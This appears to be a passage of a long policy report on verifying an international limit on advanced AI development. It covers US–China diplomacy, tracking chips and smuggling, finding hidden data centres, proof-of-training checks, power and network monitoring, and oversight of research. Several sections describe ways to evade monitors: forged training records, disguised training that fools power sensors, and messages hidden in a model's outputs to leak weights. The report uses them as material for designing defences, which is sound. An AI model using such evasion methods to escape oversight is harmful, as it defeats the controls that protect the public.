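No government has yet put such a treaty up for negotiation, but AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre's statement summarises the week.

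A declaration by 22 of the UN's 193 members shows that some governments are worried, but it does not oblige anyone to stop a training run. Almost every developer already claims to follow the principle of "human control".

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), it also promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

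The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government did not use it. Its State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a channel for "AI incidents" and a next exchange "in November 2026", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also puts the next round in November. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials from both countries had discussed AI before the visit, which may be why both governments spoke of a "next" exchange.

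Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

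The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). MIRI's design would be difficult for both governments to accept, because the Americans reject global governance and the Chinese officially prefer the UN to a council of two.

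On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

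It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither do Bessent's remarks afterwards, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

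Bessent did report one new commitment, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account does not include it. Even if both sides keep this commitment, it only limits how armies use AI and does not stop companies from building more powerful systems. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

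The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September does not limit AI development. Neither country has to stop a training run, declare a data centre or admit an inspector. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

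The incident channel could still be a first step of the kind MIRI proposes, and Miotti's treaty also includes a hotline. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their strategic arsenals until 1972, by which time the Soviet stockpile had more than tripled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also have to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce.

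## Finding and tracking AI chips

Most plans for verifying a ban on superintelligence start with AI chips because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Algorithms and expertise are harder to track, because an algorithm fits on a memory stick and researchers carry much of what they know in their heads.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks:

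- stop anyone from using monitored chips to break the agreement
- make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site
- find the existing chips that are outside monitored sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the proposed measures concern chips at monitored sites. But if inspectors cannot track new chips or find hidden ones, they will see only the chips a state chooses to show them.

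### Following a new chip from the factory to a data centre

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, monitoring of AI chips starts in the factories that make their processors, such as TSMC's, and their high-bandwidth memory. Each finished chip needs a known amount of this memory, so inspectors could compare the amount shipped with the number of chips reported. If the memory makers shipped enough for 110,000 chips and the packaging plant reported only 100,000, someone would have to explain the difference. The same factories also make phone chips, but AI chips are easy to tell apart because they have far more high-bandwidth memory.

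By the time an AI chip leaves the packaging and testing plants, it has a serial number and a cryptographic key for verifying its identity. Inspectors could record the serial number in a register and later use the key to confirm that the chip is genuine.

AI chips are hardest to track while they are being sold and shipped. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. An auditor can compare invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records for a random sample of chips. But smugglers can forge papers, and a chip in a crate cannot transmit its location. The treaty would therefore require 14 days' notice of every transfer and approval from its technical body, and would let inspectors watch the transfer. The technical body would,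 by default, approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else.

Once the chip is running in Malaysia, inspectors can check its location remotely. A trusted server sends it a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system. A skilled opponent could distort the timing or take over a server, so inspectors would still need to check some of the chips in person.

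They could also name a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing, a request for 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, but that chance would fall to about 9% if only 16 of 10,000 chips were missing.

Under the treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Without this rule, an owner could write off working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

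### Could a state make chips in secret?

A state could avoid all these checks by making its own chips in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. It would also need lithography machines that only ASML makes. If dangerous AI came to need much less computing power, simpler chips from a smaller factory might be enough. But even that factory would probably be easier to find than the small data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

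A known factory could more plausibly report fewer chips than it made. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips, as well as to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. It would also let its council cap yearly production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

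### Smuggling under American export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The results are the best available test of chip tracking, though they test a weak system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but do not give them the means to do either.

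Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. A buyer with all the smuggled chips in one place could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about three weeks, assuming 40% utilisation.

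Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts with public allegations about missing or diverted chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both methods depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, and uses a range of 10% to 80%.

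Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though it considers the sellers' stock figures unreliable.

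The largest smuggling case involves servers worth $2.5 billion from the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. To detect this, inspectors would have to switch on a sample of the machines and check the chips' cryptographic keys. In another case, the Singaporean company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count didn't show where the other 50,000 or so had gone.

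On 1 October 2026 the owner of a Californian server business was arrested for allegedly sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that in such cases investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Under a ban, developers could finish a forbidden training run in that time.

A treaty could make smuggling much harder. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips smuggled past American controls, but China would have to stop such sales if it joined the treaty. The treaty could also make location checks compulsory everywhere. The United States has been moving slowly towards requiring them for exported chips, and in March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make them mandatory. The American agency that enforces the controls has a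 small budget and outdated technology, and the treaty's members could afford to improve both. But none of this would help much if the buyer were a government that wanted to hide the chips.

### Where the existing chips are

Tracking new chips does not reveal where existing ones are. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI says Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about 25% of the total.

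Using public sources, researchers have located the facilities that hold 15% of this stock, or about 3 million chips. They have traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, which include smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The 85% of the world's chips that the search didn't locate aren't necessarily hidden. The search covered only the largest facilities, and a researcher may know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. A government that could demand sales records would learn far more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

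In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated its estimate of the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). Public estimates are therefore too imprecise to show whether a stock of that size is hidden.

Chinese sites are especially hard to count. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for China as lower bounds because information about its computing infrastructure is limited. But the largest sites there can still be detected. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That would be roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

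### Ways to find a hidden data centre

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such large cooling systems. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

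In one test of satellite images, a computer program identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all those below, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. On the other hand, the amount of computing that new chips can do with the same power grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). After two years at that rate, a 10 MW site with the latest chips could hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

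Electricity records are a separate way to find data centres, which use large amounts of power day and night. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns of use, so Scher and colleagues suggest also inspecting aluminium smelters to make sure nobody has converted them into data centres. Smaller sites are much harder to pick out, because a site with 100 H100s uses about 100 kilowatts and millions of American businesses use a similar amount. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, and its records do not cover a site that generates its own power.

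Company records can show who bought the chips. Scher and colleagues think that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Suppliers of the other specialised components that data centres need also keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking building designs to confirm that a declared data centre has no hidden space for more chips. But sales records rarely show where a chip is now, especially if it went through a reseller.

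People who work on a secret site may also reveal it. A large site needs researchers, builders and cooling technicians, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers, because states would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. But the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff largely secret for almost two decades, and a site with 1,000 chips needs very few people.

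These methods work best together. If satellites and sales records each had a 50% chance of missing a site, and their failures were independent, both would miss it only 25% of the time. But a state that hides a site will try to defeat several methods at once, so if one method fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that such a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

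### Why detection fails first

Satellites might miss a site that is large enough to break the treaty. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and by when Scher and colleagues want governments to find them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Chance of detection by satellite | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
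|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | High | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | High unless concealed | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Low | 1 month | Day 10 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Very low | 9.5 months | Day 100 |

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in three days, probably before anyone had arranged an inspection. A site with 1,000 would need about a month but might not stand out in satellite images. If a million chips are unaccounted for, they could fill a thousand of these smaller sites.

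One such run would be very unlikely to produce a superintelligence, because the treaty's limit is deliberately strict. Repeating Grok 4's training run would take about four years on 10,000 H100s and about forty on 1,000. For now, a site too small for satellites to find could be used to break the treaty, but not to match the leading developers. This margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, after two years 1,000 hidden chips could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about five months.

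Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. The other two tasks are less affected because they involve chips inspectors already know about. Inspectors can monitor a registered chip the same way whether a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips or 100. Monitoring becomes more expensive because more owners could break the agreement, but it remains possible.

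### Ways to narrow the gap

The best time to find chips is before anyone has a reason to hide them. Scher and colleagues want governments to start locating clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. They calculate how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a forbidden run, assuming faster training than the table does, and set the deadline for finding it just before then. For example, a site with 1,000 chips would need 11.7 days, so it has to be found by day 10. The schedule allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. That is more realistic than the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16.

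Governments could also buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites. These offers would probably work for universities and small companies, which mostly want to keep using their chips or get their money back, but they would not tempt anyone with a secret project.

If tracking keeps new chips out of hidden sites, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors need to find it only once. This is a strong reason to start early, because each year of delay adds more untracked computing power than the last. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

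Hidden chips will also age, but most would probably keep working for years. Companies usually replace AI chips after a few years because better ones come out, not because the old ones fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, about 98% of a hidden stock would still work after five years, though older chips may fail more often. The hidden stock would become a smaller share of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Ageing would therefore help much more if the treaty also stopped algorithms from improving.

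All these measures work better against a company hiding chips from its government than against a government hiding its own. Police can demand sales records, question technicians and pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Foreign inspectors depend on the government's cooperation for most of this, and may see only samples of its records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for finding clusters as small as 16 chips, but do not count on satellites or power records for sites with 100 chips or fewer.

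## Checking what chips and researchers are doing

Counting the chips in a data centre does not show whether they are running an old model or training a forbidden new one. An inspector could find out by reading the owner's code, data and model weights, but these are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and some of the work may be military. Most research on verification is therefore about how an owner could prove what its chips did without revealing the details.

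### Fingerprints, records and re-runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that many later plans build on. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but different weights would give a different hash.
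2. For every training run, the owner keeps a record of the data, the settings and the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record, so it cannot change its account of the run later.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must match each hash to a recorded training run.
4. The owner loads the real record into a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. These computers start from one saved set of weights, repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the next saved set. They also check the run against the rules. The inspectors learn only whether it passed.

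The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an owner who knew when the next one was coming could briefly swap in harmless weights. The re-run has to match only approximately, since small differences in how the hardware calculates make two runs of the same computation drift apart. A chip running a finished model is simpler to check, because the weights on it should match those of a model the owner has already declared.

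Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could detect training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days, with 90% probability. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 chip checks per inspector per year. MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Shavit's formula, enforcing that limit across the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would take about 1.5 million checks a year, or 1,500 inspectors. Both estimates apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit.

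### What a sample can show

Re-running every training run in full would cost as much as the original work, so inspectors would check a sample. Suppose they divide a site's recorded work into equal pieces and re-run n of them. If a fraction f of the work is illicit, the chance of catching at least one illicit piece is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the work is illicit and inspectors re-run 300 randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they catch at least one illicit piece is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A sample of 300 is enough whether the site is large or small.

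Smaller violations require more checks to catch. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy a site with 100,000 H100s for about seven hours, which is 0.08% of a year's work. Inspectors would need to re-run about 3,800 pieces of that year's work to have a 95% chance of catching the forbidden run.

The formula assumes that:

- the inspectors choose at random, and the owner cannot predict or influence their choice
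- the record covers everything the chips did
- re-running an illicit piece always exposes it

A cheating owner would try to break one of these assumptions. If a re-run exposes a forged piece only half the time, the chance that 300 checks catch the cheating in the first example falls from 95% to 78%. If the owner leaves the illicit work out of the record, re-running the rest won't reveal it.

Researchers have already fooled early versions of the re-run test with forged records. A state hiding a forbidden run might also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their training data before training starts, so they cannot invent a matching record afterwards. But he sees no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training.

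### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification in case any one of them fails. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

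Features inside a chip can log its work most precisely, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips that the other had designed or made. Separate devices can be simpler and can work with existing chips, and both countries could take samples apart to look for hidden functions. But precise measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

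Harack and colleagues at Oxford published *Verification for International AI Governance*, also in July 2025. According to the tables in Koopmanschap and Barten, the Oxford study combines inspectors, cameras and both kinds of monitoring device with proof of training, approval before a run starts and chip licences that must be renewed. It also proposes "digital perimeters", which record the data that crosses the boundary of a computing cluster.

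In 2025 most of these technical ideas existed only on paper. Researchers have since tested some of them.

### Reading a chip's power supply

A chip draws current in a different pattern when training a model than when answering questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that software trained to recognise the difference reached 97% and 98% accuracy in two earlier studies. But when operators disguised the training in ways the software had not been trained on, detection fell to 43% in the worst case.

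Kimpson instead used software that learned only the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current for 23.4 hours and hid training in five ways, such as alternating short bursts of it with permitted work. The software caught all 188 of these bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

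This is a very good result, but the test covered only one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt his tricks to the detector. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. An operator could also corrupt the sample of permitted work used to set the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to a sample of about 28 minutes made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely.

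A single meter for the whole site would be much simpler to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site with one such meter, where a large training run makes power use rise and fall about once a second. Either approach could help enforce a rule that a site may only run existing models. If some training is legal, inspectors also need records like Shavit's to tell whether a run is too large.

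### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, since a secretly trained model is much less useful if its owner cannot get it out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all the data passing through the cables. Inspectors receive only the hashes and later choose some at random. The owner must then reproduce the data behind those hashes in a secure facility, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks would give inspectors a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of the records.

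The gateway must also stop the owner from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. It overwrites the freely chosen parts of each data packet's header with random numbers, and it sends packets at fixed intervals because the gaps between them could also encode a message. Both sides contribute to the random numbers and can watch the gateway's output through splitters in the optical fibre, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

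So far Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much, but they point out that commercial equipment already does most of the gateway's individual jobs at full speed. Storage should not be an obstacle either, since the hard drives to hold a year of output from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site.

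The most serious leak is through the AI's answers. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, and its calculations vary slightly from run to run, so an owner could hide a message in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, with current methods of checking, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for doing this.

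Even a perfect gateway would not stop a secret training run inside the building. The owner could use the resulting model on site and send out only a short answer, such as the design of a better training method. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other sensors to check how the chips' time is used.

### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules. The table shows some of its ratings.

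| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' customer records, recognising training at cooperative sites, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Needs research | On-chip metering, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Several governments jointly unlocking each training run |

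The mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly the least mature. On-chip metering would count a chip's operations and could stop the chip at a limit. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and they are not secure against tampering by the chip's owner. No version of proof of training, the kind of re-run test that Shavit proposed, is yet both provably secure and practical for the largest training runs.

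A hardware off-switch would consist of thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, each of which would stop working unless the authorities renewed its licence. Nobody has made a chip with such a switch and tested it against physical attack. Many countries would also object to chips that foreign governments could turn off.

These devices don't have to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but defeating it on thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors could look for damage. A flaw that a state secretly inserted during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip of that type.

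The review cites an estimate that chips with such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work had started in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034. In the review's pessimistic scenario, chip manufacturing and training become too dispersed to control by about 2032.

### Until then, inspectors or an off position

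Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already stop known data centres from breaking a treaty if they accepted the cost. At first, inspectors would have constant access to the chips. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would switch those chips off and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. As a last resort, the whole data centre would shut down.

Inspectors can check chips' serial numbers, seals, cables and power meters, but to learn what the chips are calculating, they also need to see code and data. Inspectors with fewer technical tools need to see more of the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting how much information human auditors can take out, if necessary by physically isolating volunteers while they work. Nuclear inspectors have long accepted constant escorts from the host country.

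Staffing the inspections would be fairly cheap. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all times at every data centre above 10 megawatts would take about 3,000 to 11,000 people working 40-hour weeks. That is many more than the IAEA employs, but far fewer than work in the AI industry.

Switching chips off would cost far more. At about $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes $600 million a year, not counting lost income. At the same price, switching off all 20 million H100-equivalents would idle about $600 billion of hardware and take away AI services that people already use. Governments might accept this for a few weeks in an emergency, but probably not for the years it would take to develop better tools.

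### Research leaves fewer traces

A large training run needs a data centre, but researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. MIRI's treaty, on which Scher was lead author, would leave twice that number unmonitored.

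Scher lists 28 ways to check whether restrictions on research are being followed, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. Governments could offer informants anonymity, money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting violations of financial law pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

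Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. They could search property and computers with a warrant, perhaps from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. Undercover agents could offer people jobs on a fake secret project to see who was willing to break the law.

AI companies could continue permitted work under closer supervision. Scher suggests permanent auditors in their offices, like the resident inspectors that the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI software could read the companies' code and pass only suspicious parts to a person. Researchers might have to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. Several employees from different departments could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. A government running a secret programme could easily get false signatures,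 but an employee at an ordinary company might refuse to risk prosecution by signing a false statement.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that two other plans, including MIRI's treaty, include tracking researchers' employment, which is not one of the 28 mechanisms. If several experts left their jobs at about the same time and stopped publishing, a secret project might have hired them. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and correctly suspected a bomb project. Today this method would also produce many false leads, because people leave AI companies to start businesses, care for children or retire.

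Researchers working in secret would still find it hard to use their discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and training a frontier model takes a large cluster. Inspectors could check the code of every training run at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods, which would keep these researchers from using those sites. Scher considers this check especially valuable, though it would not help if the researchers had a large hidden site.

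Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. Even 1% could matter if it included a state's best researchers.

### The cost to researchers' freedom

Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger varies greatly between mechanisms. A confidential channel for whistleblowers intrudes on very few people. Monitoring software on researchers' computers, or secure offices that ban phones, would make thousands of law-abiding people work under conditions normally found in an intelligence agency. A government with a list of AI experts, their employers and their contacts could also use it against those who criticised its policies.

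Mass lie-detector screening would harm many innocent people even if the tests were fairly accurate. Suppose governments tested 10,000 researchers, ten of whom were breaking the rules. If the test caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent, it would flag eight offenders and 999 innocent people. Scher thinks a weak signal could still be a reason to investigate further, although he notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing better ones because governments could abuse them.

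Reviewing plans and papers in advance would probably block too much research. The later effects of research are hard to predict, as the transformer showed, and reviewers risk more blame for approving a dangerous method than for blocking a useful one. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes, including those in safety research. Automated review could reduce the delay, but software would be no better at predicting where an idea might lead.

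A less intrusive system would closely monitor the main AI companies and large clusters, and rely on whistleblowers to report violations elsewhere. Some small-scale research would escape notice, but this seems a reasonable tradeoff for leaving most scientists alone, at least while turning the results into a dangerous model requires a large cluster.

### When AI systems do the research

Whistleblowing and interviews work best when a project needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If AI did most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%. It could be lower still, because a government would find it easier to choose 20 loyal people than 287.

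AI systems that do research would be easier to monitor than human researchers in some ways. Recording everything a model does raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person. Developers could also train models to refuse forbidden research and report anyone who asked for it, though a state with its own copy of a model could retrain it to do neither.

Scher's first line of defence is to prevent the development of AI that can do AI research. This may be partly too late, since existing models already do a growing share of AI companies' research, although Scher notes that people remain important. His second is to keep the weights of such models from spreading, but he doubts that companies can protect them from a well-equipped state.

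At monitored sites, inspectors could allow chips to run only approved models, or use software to search prompts and answers for signs of forbidden research. The closest precedent for approved models is copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record. AI companies already search for other prohibited uses, but it is much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the search covers everything. Users might disguise research as something else, and searching would extend monitoring from AI researchers to everyone who uses a chatbot.

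These measures do nothing about chips that inspectors have not found. Today a secret research project needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do all the research, chips will be enough. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip can produce about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and that each copy of a model takes about 30 milliseconds per token. At those rates, 100 hidden chips could run about 6,000 copies of a model at once. Nobody knows how quickly those copies would make progress. Experts disagree about how much AI research depends on large experiments, and the copies would have to share their chips with any experiments they ran.

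## Sanctions, sabotage and force against a state that refuses

Inspectors who find a forbidden project cannot stop it if the government behind it refuses to cooperate, and they have no access to a state that never joined the agreement. Member states would then have to cut off what the project needs, penalise the state heavily enough that it gives the project up, or disable the project themselves. Governments have tried all three against weapons programmes.

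### The steps in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues set out measures of increasing severity. They differ in who can take them and what proof is needed.

| Measure | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any member | A concern; the accused member has five days to answer |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | Credible information; the host must open the site within 24 hours |
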